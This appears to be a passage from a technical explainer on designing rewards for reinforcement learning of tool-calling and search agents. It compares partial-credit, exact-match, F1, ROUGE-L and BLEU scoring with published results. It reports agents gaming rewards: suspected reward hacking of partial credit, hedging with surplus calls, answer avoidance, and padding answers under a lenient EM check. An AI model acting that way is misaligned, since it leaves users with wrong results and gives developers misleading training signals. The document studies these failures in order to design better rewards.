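Here $g_{\sigma(i)}$ is the reference call paired with $p_i$. Ni and colleagues' pseudo-code omits the last term of the denominator, so it would give a single perfect call only 0.5. Their worked examples match the equation if $|P \cap G|$ counts all paired calls, not just identical ones. For example, the WordPress call from the previous section has one of the reference's two arguments and gets 0.5, whereas the pseudo-code would give it 0.25.

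### When the agent calls the wrong tool

Suppose the agent calls `cancel_flight` with the correct booking code, date and cabin. In ToolRL's formula, this call gets 0 for the tool name, 1 for the argument names and 3 for the values. The total is again 4 out of 5 and the reward again 1.8, so cancelling the flight earns the same reward as moving it to the wrong day. Read literally, the formula lets a predicted call pair with a reference call to a different tool. Implementations should forbid such pairings.

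A real `cancel_flight` would probably take only the booking code, and the call would then get −1.4. But tools with identical arguments are common. An airline could have a `quote_change` tool that returns the price of moving a flight and takes the same three arguments as `change_flight`. An agent that called `quote_change` instead would get 1.8 without moving the flight.

In *MATCH*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) prevent this by gating, which means giving credit for one part only if another part is correct. A call earns 0.4 for the right tool name. If the name is right, it earns another 0.3 for exactly the right set of argument names. If those are right too, it earns a final 0.3 for having every value correct. A call with the wrong tool earns nothing, even if its arguments are right. A call with only the date wrong earns 0.7, and so does one with the wrong date, booking and cabin, because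 the last 0.3 requires every value to be correct. Laskar and colleagues and Ni and colleagues also give no credit for a wrong tool's arguments, because they pair calls only if the tool names agree.

The table shows how each rule scores three faulty calls. ToolRL scores in the calculation above range from −3 to 3, so the table converts them to a share of that range. The scores for ToolRL, Tool-R0 and MATCH exclude the separate format reward. Tool-N1 is a set of models from Nvidia, whose training is discussed further below.

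| Rule | Date is 11 December | Date left out | `cancel_flight` with the right arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool-N1, partial version | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ToolRL | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Laskar and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Tool-R0 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Sim-RL | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0 |
| MATCH | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 |

The advantage GRPO computes from each score depends on the other scores in the group. Suppose one of four rollouts is correct, one has the wrong date and two cancel the flight. Laskar and colleagues' rule scores them 1, 0.83, 0.2 and 0.2, which become advantages of 1.22, 0.76, −0.99 and −0.99. Training therefore makes the wrong date more likely, even though the group contains a correct call. Under the binary reward, the rollout with the wrong date would have an advantage of −0.58.

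Once the model stops cancelling flights, training discourages the wrong date instead of reinforcing it. In a group with three correct calls and one with the wrong date, the wrong call's advantage is −1.73 whether it earns partial credit of 0.83 or an exact-match reward of 0, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. Partial credit therefore teaches the model to choose the right tool first and the right date later. It keeps reinforcing the wrong date only if the model rarely or never produces the right one.

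### Surplus and missing calls

An agent can also make a surplus call, such as cancelling the return journey after moving the right flight. The partial-credit rules range from halving the reward to ignoring that call altogether:

| Rule | Surplus call to another tool | Surplus call to the same tool | One of two reference calls missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ToolRL | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
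| Laskar and colleagues | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Tool-R0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Sim-RL | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MATCH | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

In ToolRL, a surplus call lowers the reward only if it adds a new tool name. If the agent calls `change_flight` correctly and then calls it again on a stranger's booking, the set of names is still `change_flight`, and nothing else in the formula counts predicted calls, so the output gets the full reward. MATCH neither rewards nor penalizes surplus calls.

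Acikgoz and colleagues divide the score by $1 + 0.25e$ when there are $e$ surplus calls, so the first removes a fifth of the reward and each later one removes less. Laskar and colleagues subtract a flat 0.1 per surplus call, which is less than their penalty for an invented argument. They cut the argument score by a quarter for each argument that isn't in the reference, so one invented argument lowers an otherwise perfect reward to 0.875.

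Their rule is also lenient about missing calls. If two travellers want to move their flights and the agent moves only one, the argument average covers only the call it made and equals 1, so the reward is 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.5 = 0.85. Averaging over all reference calls, as Acikgoz and colleagues do, would lower the reward to 0.6.

A weak penalty for extra calls can make hedging worthwhile. Suppose the agent can't tell whether the traveller said 10 or 11 December and thinks both are equally likely. If it sends a call for each date, the flight ends up on whichever date it sent last. Under MATCH's rule, those two calls still earn 1, while a single guess earns 0.85 on average. ToolRL's formula also favours making both calls. Laskar and colleagues' penalty is just large enough to favour a single guess, which averages 0.92, while two calls earn at most 0.9. Under Sim-RL, two calls earn at most 0.5.

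The right penalty for an extra call depends on the tool, because an extra search wastes only a moment, while an extra cancellation can leave someone without a holiday. A developer who knows which tools change data can score the whole output 0 if it contains an extra call to one of them, and subtract a small amount for an extra lookup.

### What happened when researchers compared the rewards

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, found that a binary reward worked better than partial credit. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on xLAM and part of ToolACE. The binary reward was 1 if the output had its reasoning and call in the right markers and the call matched the reference exactly. The partial-credit reward gave 0.2 for the format and another 0.2 for the tool name. On BFCL's single-turn tasks, the model averaged 84.82 with the binary reward, 82.58 with partial credit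 for both format and tool name, and 83.74 with partial credit for format alone.

Almost all of the gap came from tasks built on user-contributed functions, where the model scored 80.38 with the binary reward and 76.61 with partial credit. Zhang and colleagues suspect reward hacking, in which the model learns to collect partial rewards instead of getting the whole call right. The scores are consistent with that explanation, but also with others. Dropping the format requirement from the binary reward lowered the overall score by 2.88 points, more than switching to partial credit did.

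Three other groups found the opposite:

| Study | Model | Test | Binary or all-or-nothing | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | BFCL, single-turn | 84.82 | 82.58 |
| Qian and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | BFCL V3 | 36.72 | 46.20 |
| Qian and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | BFCL V3 | 51.40 | 52.98 |
| Qian and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | BFCL V3 | 35.95 | 44.10 |
| Ni and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | BFCL V3 | 51.05 | 51.70 |
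| Ni and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | ACEBench | 35.70 | 53.00 |
| MATCH | Qwen2.5-7B | BFCL V3 | 53.91 | 59.62 |
| MATCH | Qwen2.5-7B | API-Bank | 60.47 | 66.67 |

Only the two scores within a row are comparable, because the same model scored differently in different papers' evaluations. Before any training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 86.46 on BFCL's simpler tasks in Zhang and colleagues' evaluation and 66.02 in Qian and colleagues'.

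Qian and colleagues trained on 4,000 examples and made the reward coarser in steps. In the coarsest version, the correctness reward depended only on whether the whole set of calls matched, though the model could still earn a separate point for format. At 1.5B, this lowered the overall score by more than nine points, but the score on the basic test of writing calls fell only from 77.96 to 76.44. Most of the drop came from the model making calls when none of the available tools suited the request. In those cases, the model trained with partial credit correctly made no call 56% of the time, compared with 12% for the one trained with the coarsest reward.

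That failure may have little to do with partial credit. Qian and colleagues say they did not explicitly train the models to reject irrelevant tools. The same 1.5B model scored 82% on this before any training, but it also fell to 16% when they shrank the range of the correctness reward and to 5% when they rewarded longer reasoning, though both of those rewards kept partial credit. Many kinds of training seem to have easily damaged this ability. The Llama result is better evidence for partial credit, because the two rewards led to almost equal scores for rejecting irrelevant tools (62.2% and 61.9%), while the scores for writing calls differed by 22 points.

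Before reinforcement learning, Ni and colleagues trained their 0.6B model by distillation, meaning that it learned to imitate a larger model's output probabilities. They tried seven distillation settings, each followed by Sim-RL. On BFCL, the seven scores ranged from 50.62 to 51.83. The binary reward's 51.05 falls within that range, so the BFCL difference is too small to mean much. On ACEBench, the scores ranged from 47.8 to 53.0. The reported 53.0 is the best of the seven, but even the worst is 12 points above the binary reward's score.

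The binary reward lowered that model's ACEBench score, which was 39.0 before reinforcement learning. ToolRL's reward, applied to the same starting model, raised the ACEBench score only to 40.5 and lowered the BFCL score from 49.6 to 48.6. So most of Sim-RL's gain on ACEBench came from something other than partial credit in itself. Sim-RL gives credit for similar strings, grades text replies by ROUGE-L and gives −1 for a format error. The experiment compared whole rewards, so it doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

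In the cleanest comparison, *MATCH* trains the same 7B model on ToolRL's 4,000 examples with each of three rewards. On API-Bank, a test of tool use in dialogues, the model scored 60.47 with the binary reward, 64.32 with ToolRL's and 66.67 with the gated reward. The rewards ranked the same on BFCL, with scores of 53.91, 57.73 and 59.62.

Laskar and colleagues report results only for partial credit, although their code has a switch for a binary reward that would have let them compare the two across six model sizes. They show that the choice of reward may matter less than the choice of training method. When the test examples came from the same dataset as the training examples, supervised fine-tuning, which imitates the reference calls, did best in 15 of 18 settings, and GRPO with their partial-credit reward did best in two. On other datasets, GRPO did better by an average of less than a point.

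### Why the results conflict

Model size doesn't explain the disagreement, since Zhang and colleagues and *MATCH* started from the same 7B model and reached opposite conclusions. In Qian and colleagues' experiments, partial credit helped the Llama model far more than the Qwen model of the same size. Starting ability fits those results better. The two models that gained eight or nine points had scored about 20 on BFCL before training, while the one that gained less than two had scored 33. That is only three models, but it makes sense that a model that seldom gets a call completely right would learn little from a reward given only for completely correct calls.

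This is the problem of silent groups, in which every rollout gets the same reward. Qian and colleagues and *MATCH* both used only four rollouts per prompt. At a 10% success rate, a binary reward leaves 66% of groups of four silent, compared with 43% for groups of eight. Partial credit is therefore more valuable when groups are small.

There are other ways to get fewer silent groups, and they offer a test of this explanation. If partial credit helps by breaking ties, it should help less when the training prompts produce fewer ties to begin with. *MATCH* also includes a scheduler that, in each pass through the data, picks prompts near the model's current average difficulty and adds some harder ones. Liu and colleagues ran each reward with and without it:

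| Reward | API-Bank, all prompts | API-Bank, selected prompts | BFCL, all prompts | BFCL, selected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 60.47 | 64.82 | 53.91 | 57.38 |
| ToolRL | 64.32 | 65.33 | 57.73 | 60.05 |
| MATCH, gated | 66.67 | 72.19 | 59.62 | 62.87 |

Selecting prompts helped the binary reward about as much as switching to ToolRL's reward did. With selected prompts, ToolRL's lead over the binary reward shrank from 3.9 points to 0.5 on API-Bank and from 3.8 to 2.7 on BFCL, as expected if its reward helps by reducing ties. The gated reward's lead didn't shrink on API-Bank and barely shrank on BFCL, so fewer ties can't be the whole reason the gated reward worked.

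Taking more rollouts also helps. The Shopee LLM Team (2025), in *Each Prompt Matters*, cut the rate of silent groups by 17% by enlarging the groups when training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. The team also penalized length and repetition, which gives tied rollouts different rewards. But if four tool calls all have the wrong date and one has slightly shorter reasoning, GRPO will reinforce that one, and the model learns to shorten its reasoning instead of correcting the date. Partial credit at least breaks ties by something related to the task.

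Ni and colleagues offer a different explanation: a binary reward penalizes valid calls that differ from the reference. Partial credit does little to fix this. Suppose two rollouts for the WordPress request include the optional argument and two leave it out. Sim-RL gives rewards of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, while a binary reward gives 1, 1, 0 and 0. GRPO standardizes both sets of rewards to advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1, so Sim-RL discourages the valid shorter calls just as strongly. It helps them only when the group also contains a lower-scoring rollout.

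The most convincing explanation for Zhang and colleagues' result is that their partial reward gave no credit for correct arguments. If all four rollouts call `change_flight` in the right format, one with a wrong date and three with a wrong date and a wrong booking code, each gets 0.4. Because the rewards are equal, the group provides no learning signal, just as under the binary reward. The scheme could only help a model that still struggled with format or choosing the tool. It also reinforced calls with entirely wrong arguments whenever another rollout in the group did worse.

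An experiment in *MATCH* supports this. With selected prompts, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the tool name, then tool and argument names, then argument values as well. The API-Bank scores were 64.15, 69.51 and 72.19, compared with 64.82 for the binary reward. The tool-name-only reward isn't identical to Zhang and colleagues' scheme, which still gave extra reward for a perfect call, but the results suggest that partial credit helps only if it covers the arguments.

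The exact weights seem to matter less. Liu and colleagues tried seven ways of dividing the reward among tool name, argument names and values, and API-Bank scores stayed between 69.3 and 72.5. All seven beat ToolRL's reward under the same scheduler. The two designs differ in more than gating, since *MATCH* also gives no credit for values unless every value is right. For the flight agent, a sensible starting point is to give no credit for arguments if the tool is wrong, give credit for each correct value if the tool is right, and keep a clear gap between the rewards for the best wrong call and a correct one. If the model already gets a fair proportion of calls completely right, a binary reward with well-chosen prompts is simpler and leaves fewer rewards to exploit.

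## Scoring short answers by exact match or token F1

After the agent moves the flight, the traveller might ask, "What date am I flying now?" A correct answer is only a few words long, so a program can score it almost as easily as a tool-call argument. Research on such answers mostly uses search agents, which look up facts and finish with a name, a date or a number. Developers often reward these agents by exact match (EM) or by token F1, which gives partial credit for shared words.

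Researchers usually trace both scores, which are older than search agents, to *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a dataset of more than 100,000 questions whose answers were segments of a given passage. Comparing words made sense there because the passage fixed the wording of the answer. A search agent writes its own answer, so a correct one can more easily differ in wording from the reference.

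### Finding the answer and cleaning it up

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a search agent that several later studies copy. The prompt tells the model to reason and then write either a search query or a final answer, each between its own pair of tags. After each query, the software retrieves passages and adds them to the text, and the model continues. The rollout ends when the model gives an answer or reaches the action limit. The training update excludes the retrieved passages because the model didn't write them.

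The reward program extracts the text between the answer tags. In Search-R1, the whole reward is EM. The prompt asks for the answer without a detailed explanation, which matters because the flight agent would get 0 under EM if it put "You are flying on 10 December 2026" between the tags and the reference was "10 December 2026". *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) scores the last answer if a rollout contains several, and gives 0 if it contains none.

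The program cleans up both texts before comparing them. AgentFly's *Question Answering Rewards*, the documentation of a software package for training agents, lists the usual steps: converting to lower case, removing punctuation, removing the articles "a", "an" and "the", and reducing repeated spaces to one. "The White House." and "white house" then match.

As with tool calls, clean-up can make different answers equal. Removing articles turns "hepatitis A" into "hepatitis" and leaves a multiple-choice answer of "A" empty.

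Small differences in the code can also change the score. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* that "56,000" scored 0 against the reference "56000", although their clean-up removes punctuation. Deleting the comma would have made the two equal, so their program may have replaced it with a space, which would leave "56" and "000".

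Many datasets list several accepted answers for each question. For the palace where Henry VIII was born, TriviaQA accepts both "Greenwich Palace" and "Palace of Placentia". *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) defines EM for such a list $\mathcal{A}$ as 1 if the cleaned-up answer equals any cleaned-up entry in $\mathcal{A}$, and 0 otherwise. For token F1, the program compares the answer with every entry and keeps the highest score.

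### Working out the two scores

Token F1 combines precision, the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times \text{shared words}}{\text{words in answer} + \text{words in reference}}$$

With the reference "Barack Obama", the answer "Obama" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, so its F1 is 2/3. The table shows scores for more answers to that question and to the traveller's.

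| Reference | Answer | EM | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | Obama | 0 | 0.67 |
| | Barack Hussein Obama | 0 | 0.80 |
| | Michelle Obama (wrong) | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 December 2026 | December 10, 2026 | 0 | 1.00 |
| | December 10th, 2026 | 0 | 0.67 |
| | 11 December 2026 (wrong) | 0 | 0.67 |
| | 2026-12-10 | 0 | 0 |

Exact match scores every answer in the table 0, including five correct ones. Token F1 gives the reordered date full marks because it ignores word order, but it gives "December 10th, 2026" the same score as the wrong date. The date in the booking system's own format scores 0 because deleting the hyphens leaves the single word "20261210".

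Adding accepted answers to the list fixes EM but can make F1 worse. If the list for the first question also contains "Obama", the answer "Obama" rightly earns 1 under both scores. But the F1 of the wrong answer "Michelle Obama" also rises, from 0.5 to 0.67, because it now contains the only word in one of the references.

Partial credit can reinforce a wrong answer even when another rollout is right, as it can with a nearly correct tool call. If four rollouts answer "Barack Obama", "Michelle Obama", "Joe Biden" and "George Bush", their F1 rewards are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and GRPO gives "Michelle Obama" an advantage of 0.30.

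Implementations also differ on repeated words. Wan and colleagues define F1 on sets of words, so "Obama Obama Obama" scores the same 0.67 as "Obama". A program that counts each occurrence would give it 0.4. AgentFly makes an exception for yes-or-no questions and requires an exact match. Otherwise "yes, but only in 2009" would get some credit for containing "yes".

Wan and colleagues compared F1 with a judge model on 1,176 question-answer pairs and listed typical errors. A director's birthday that was two years off scored an F1 of 0.67, as did "Laurel McGraw Wagner" for "Lauren McGraw Wagner". An answer that confused $2\mathbb{Z}$, the even integers, with $\mathbb{Z}_2$, the integers modulo 2, scored a full 1. Correct answers that scored 0 included "Second" for "2" and, to a question about who makes the decisions in an autocracy, "Autocrat" for "one person".

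### A direct comparison of EM and F1 as rewards

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, trained search agents with each score as the reward. They replicated Search-R1's search pipeline and trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. They changed the prompt so that the model searched or answered without first writing out its reasoning. Each search returned three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

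Xu and colleagues trained for 600 steps with PPO, sampling one rollout per question. PPO is older than GRPO and doesn't need a group of rollouts, because it trains a second network to predict the reward and compares each rollout with that prediction.

They tested the models on seven question sets. Most questions in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA need only one fact, while those in HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle require the agent to connect several. The table gives the averages over all seven sets.

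| Model | Test score | Trained on F1 | Trained on EM | Trained on F1 with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | EM | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.429 |
| 7B | F1 | 0.471 | 0.496 | 0.525 |
| 3B | EM | 0.288 | 0.297 | 0.321 |
| 3B | F1 | 0.350 | 0.352 | 0.400 |

The models trained on F1 had lower F1 scores than those trained on EM, by 2.5 points at 7B and 0.2 points at 3B. The 7B model trained on F1 also had lower EM scores on six of the seven question sets, all except 2WikiMultiHopQA.

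Part of the difference may come from answer length. During the first 250 steps, before training became unstable, answers averaged 2.85 words or word-pieces under F1 and 2.42 under EM. This is expected from the formulas, because adding one unnecessary word to a correct two-word answer lowers F1 from 1 to 0.8 but EM from 1 to 0.

*ZeroSearch* (2025) reports the opposite problem. Under an EM reward, its agent wrote very long answers to raise the chance of including the right one, so the paper switched to F1. Long answers can't help under EM as defined here, because the whole answer has to match. The reported behavior makes sense if the paper's EM reward only checked whether the reference appeared somewhere in the answer.

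### How the agent stopped answering

The larger problem in the F1 runs was a collapse in which the agent stopped giving answers, which Xu and colleagues call answer avoidance. They explain that a rollout that ends without an answer earns 0, as does a wrong answer that shares no words with the reference, so the model loses little by not answering questions it usually gets wrong. As more rollouts end without an answer, the average reward falls sharply.

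Accuracy on the questions the agent still answered stayed fairly stable, which is how they identified the cause. The overall score is the answer rate multiplied by the accuracy on answered questions. An agent that is right on 45% of the questions it answers scores 0.43 overall when it answers 95% of all questions, and 0.18 when it answers 40%. A chart of the reward alone would look the same if the agent had kept answering but got more answers wrong.

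This explanation is incomplete, because EM also gives 0 to both a missing and a wrong answer. F1 gives the agent more reason to answer, since a wrong answer can earn partial credit. Scoring both as 0 explains why the agent keeps avoiding answers once it starts, but not why this happened under F1 and not under EM.

Other runs in the same study suggest that the problem isn't specific to F1. With EM as the reward, training also collapsed when the prompt required written reasoning before every action. In one rollout from that run, the agent was asked when the first Curious George book came out. It found a passage giving 1941, repeated "1941" over and over in its reasoning, and never submitted it. The reference answer was 1939, so 1941 would have earned 0 anyway. Training with EM also often collapsed when Xu and colleagues replaced PPO with GRPO.

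Agents that search code can fail in a similar way. In *CodeScout* (2026), the agent has to find the files, modules and functions relevant to a problem, and its reward adds an F1 score for each. In early experiments with a 14B model, the agent often used up all its steps without submitting anything, and rewards fell to nearly zero.

### Penalizing a missing answer

Xu and colleagues repaired the F1 reward with two small deductions:

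$$R = F_1 - 0.1 \cdot [\text{no search}] - 0.1 \cdot [\text{no answer}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the agent omitted that action and 0 otherwise. A wrong answer after a search still earns 0, but a search without an answer now earns −0.1, and doing neither earns −0.2. A correct answer from memory earns 0.9. With these deductions, training remained stable and the agent kept answering. The resulting models had the best averages in the table, although at 7B they beat the EM-trained model by only 0.7 points in EM.

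The study doesn't show that partial credit caused that lead. Xu and colleagues didn't train on EM with the same penalties, which might have raised its scores too, and they didn't test the two penalties separately. They report one score for each reward and don't say how many runs they did, so the 0.7-point difference at 7B could be due to chance. The gains at 3B are more convincing, because F1 with penalties beat EM on all seven question sets.

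Other developers penalize missing answers much more heavily. *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (Zheng, McKee and colleagues, 2025) gives −1 if the agent submits no answer. *Agent-as-Tool* (Zhang, 2025) gives −2 if the answer isn't correctly formatted. Both use GRPO, where a large penalty can have an unwanted effect. The table shows the advantages for a group with one correct answer, two wrong answers that earn 0, and one missing answer.

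| Reward for no answer | Correct answer | Each wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| −0.1 | 1.72 | −0.50 | −0.72 |
| −1 | 1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| −2 | 1.15 | 0.23 | −1.61 |

If a missing answer scores −2, it pulls the group's average reward below zero, so the update makes the wrong answers more likely even though the group contains a correct one. If it scores −0.1, the agent still has a reason to answer, and wrong answers keep most of their negative advantage.

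If no response in the group is correct, however, even a deduction of 0.1 for a missing answer reinforces guessing. Three wrong answers and one missing answer get advantages of 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73. This is a problem if the agent sometimes can't find the answer. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) treats an explicit reply such as "not enough information" as a legitimate way to end a search. Under F1 with penalties, that reply avoids the deduction if it is inside the answer tags, but it earns no more than a wrong guess. A developer who wants the agent to admit uncertainty has to include questions with that reply as the reference answer, or reward the reply separately.

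Penalizing searches is also risky. *PiCA* (2026) combined F1 with a deduction for every search step. The agent learned faster at first, but its performance collapsed after training step 100. *CodeScout* instead added 1 to the reward if the agent finished in exactly the maximum number of steps. This encourages the agent to submit in time, but also to use every available step.

Another common remedy is a small reward for correct format, but results are mixed. Wan and colleagues gave a small reward for wrong answers in the right format and found almost no effect. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) found that a format reward with a small weight did little, while one with too large a weight could make the model learn the format but give worse answers.

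*Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) counts a collapse when the average F1 reward has reached 98% of its peak and later stays below 80% of the peak for five consecutive steps. Plotting the answer rate next to the accuracy on answered questions would also show whether the agent had stopped answering.

### The opposite result in a small model

Jayadas and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a much smaller model and found that EM was the worst reward. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B with GRPO on MuSiQue, using groups of five rollouts. The three rewards were EM, F1, and F1 with a floor of 0.1 for a well-formed answer that shares no words with the reference. They did three training runs with each reward and tested the trained models on the same seven question sets that Xu and colleagues used.

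| Reward | Average EM in the first 180 steps | Multi-hop test rollouts without a completed answer |
|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.271 | 22.8% |
| F1 | 0.305 | 12.7% |
| F1 with a floor | 0.307 | 5.0% |

The untrained model scored 0.092. EM came last in all three runs, and the EM-trained models also had the lowest average F1. If the rewards made no difference, the probability that a reward chosen in advance would come last all three times is $(1/3)^3$, or about 4%. The probability that some reward would do so is 11%, so the ranking is only suggestive.

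Here, the model trained on EM failed to answer most often. Training on plain F1 didn't prevent missing answers either, but it didn't cause a collapse. Among completed rollouts with two searches, the EM-trained model was the most accurate, at 0.386 compared with 0.378 for F1 and 0.341 for F1 with the floor. The main weakness of EM training was therefore that the agent often kept going until it hit a limit.

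Jayadas and colleagues think EM did badly because it left too many groups silent. At the start of training, the model matched the reference in fewer than 5% of rollouts. If rollouts are independent, at least 78% of groups of five would be silent under EM. They didn't record how many groups were silent, so they couldn't confirm this, and they note that larger groups might help as much as a different reward.

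That would also help explain why Xu and colleagues got a different result. Their larger models probably found exact answers more often, and PPO doesn't use groups, so it can't have groups that give no training signal. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Jayadas and colleagues also cite R1-Searcher, another search agent, for which F1 beat EM at 7B in a single run.

More training might also have changed the ranking. In the longest run, the EM-trained model rose from 0.249 in the first 180 steps to 0.318 by step 310, slightly above F1 with a floor but still below F1's 0.352. All the scores are somewhat too high because Jayadas and colleagues chose each model's best checkpoint using the same questions they scored it on.

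The study also shows why developers shouldn't compare rewards by their training curves. Early in training, all three versions matched the reference equally often, but their average rewards were 0.045 for EM, 0.072 for F1 and 0.113 for F1 with the floor, because each reward scored wrong answers differently.

### Asking a judge model instead

A judge model can mark "Second" as equivalent to "2" and reject Michelle Obama as the wrong person. Wan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to search the live web, replacing the F1 reward with a correct-or-incorrect verdict from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a cheap language model. Averaged over three runs, the agent trained with the judge did substantially better than the one trained on F1.

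A more expensive Gemini model graded the test, so the trained agent might have learned to write answers that suit Gemini graders in particular. Two checks make this less likely. Training with GPT-5-Nano, from a different company, as the judge worked about equally well. The two Gemini models also gave the same grade to 97.62% of 1,176 answers, and when Wan and colleagues read the 28 disagreements, the cheap model was wrong in 15 and the expensive one in 13. The grading was easy, though, because the answers were short and each had a reference.

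Using a judge instead of F1 matters less when the aim is only to rank finished models. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) compared four models by F1 and by a judge and found no systematic difference in the ranking. But the judge's average scores were all between 3.22 and 3.39 out of 5, so there was little difference between the models to rank.

Some recent search agents are trained on token F1 and others on a judge's score. *SearchGym* (2026) trains on token F1 but tests with a judge. *Rufus-Air* (2026) trains on a judge's score between 0 and 1, with partial credit for incomplete lists. The agent can earn a positive reward only if it gives an explicit final answer and makes at least two successful tool calls. The judge has to grade 512 rollouts per training step and doesn't always give the same answer the same score.

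Zheng and colleagues combine the two by multiplying the judge's verdict, 1 or 0, by token F1, so "Michelle Obama" earns 0 and "Obama" earns 0.67. They included F1 to keep answers short, since a judge might accept a long explanation that contains the right answer. Their agent answers questions about long conversations, and the share of its answers that the judge marked correct rose from 48.55% to 66.79%. They didn't test the judge or F1 alone, so the contribution of each is unknown.

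Multiplying F1 by the judge's score keeps wrong answers from earning a reward, but correct answers can still be rejected. For example, "autocrat" would earn 0 against the reference "one person", even if the judge accepted it. One alternative is to use the judge's verdict as the reward and subtract a little for each word beyond a set length.

The answer to the traveller's question about the date doesn't need a judge, because the program can compare dates as it would when scoring a tool call. A judge is more useful for names and phrases that no one can list in advance.

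## Scoring long answers by shared words or embeddings

The message that confirms the change can take many more forms than a bare date. Exact match would reject almost all of them, and token F1 can score a false message above a true one. Suppose the reference is "Your flight has been moved to 10 December". The false message "Your flight has not been moved to 10 December" adds one word to the reference's eight, so its F1 is 16/17, or about 0.94. A message with the wrong date, 11 December, differs in one word of eight and scores 0.875. "Done, you now fly on the 10th" is true but scores 0, because "you" doesn't match "your" and "10th" doesn't match "10".

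ROUGE-L and BLEU also count shared words, but their scores depend on word order. Cosine similarity and BERTScore compare embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent text, so different words with similar meanings can match.

### Counting words in order

ROUGE-L starts from the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. Other words may stand in between. If the series has $L$ words, the output $c$ words and the reference $r$ words, then

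$$P = \frac{L}{c}, \qquad R = \frac{L}{r}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2L}{c+r}$$

Inserting "not" leaves all eight reference words in order, so the false message gets a ROUGE-L score of 16/17 = 0.94. The wrong date leaves seven, for a score of 14/16 = 0.875. Both scores equal token F1 because neither error reorders the matching words. ROUGE-L and token F1 differ when words change places. If the reference is "Your flight has been moved from 12 December to 10 December" and the agent swaps the dates, every word still matches, so token F1 is 1. The longest common subsequence has only nine of the eleven words, so ROUGE-L is 0.82.

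BLEU counts runs of adjacent words, called n-grams. For runs of one, two, three and four words, it computes the share $p_n$ of the output's runs that also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & c > r \\ e^{1 - r/c} & c \le r \end{cases}$$

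The fragment "Your flight has been" would score 1 without the penalty, because all its runs occur in the reference. The penalty lowers its score to $e^{-1} = 0.37$.

For the wrong date, the four shares are 7/8, 5/7, 4/6 and 3/5. Their product is 0.25, and its fourth root is 0.71. The message with "not" scores lower, at 0.60, because inserting a word in the middle breaks up more runs of words than changing one near the end. BLEU's deduction depends on where the error falls, regardless of how the error affects the traveller.

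The table also includes a true message that uses the reference's words in a different order. The scores ignore capitalization and punctuation, but only token F1 ignores "the".

| Message | True? | Token F1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your flight has not been moved to 10 December | No | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Your flight has been moved to 11 December | No | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 10 December is the date your flight has been moved to | Yes | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
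| Done, you now fly on the 10th | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If these were the four rollouts in a GRPO group, ROUGE-L would give them advantages of 0.89, 0.71, 0.05 and −1.65. Training would make both false messages more likely and the short true one much less likely.

As with short answers, adding references corrects some scores and inflates others. If "Done, you now fly on the 10th" is also a reference, that message scores 1, but "Done, you now fly on the 11th" scores 0.86 under ROUGE-L.

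### Origins in translation and summarization

Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU for machine translation in 2002, and Lin introduced ROUGE for summaries in 2004. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) tested their embedding-based score, *BERTScore*, on translations and image captions. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) traces the history of training on such scores through work on statistical translation, including a 2007 comparison of training methods, to MIXER, a 2015 algorithm that used BLEU to train neural networks. Noisy updates made early reinforcement learning on BLEU unstable.

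### Comparing embeddings

An encoder is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers that is often several hundred long. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine of 1, because they point in the same direction and length doesn't affect the cosine.

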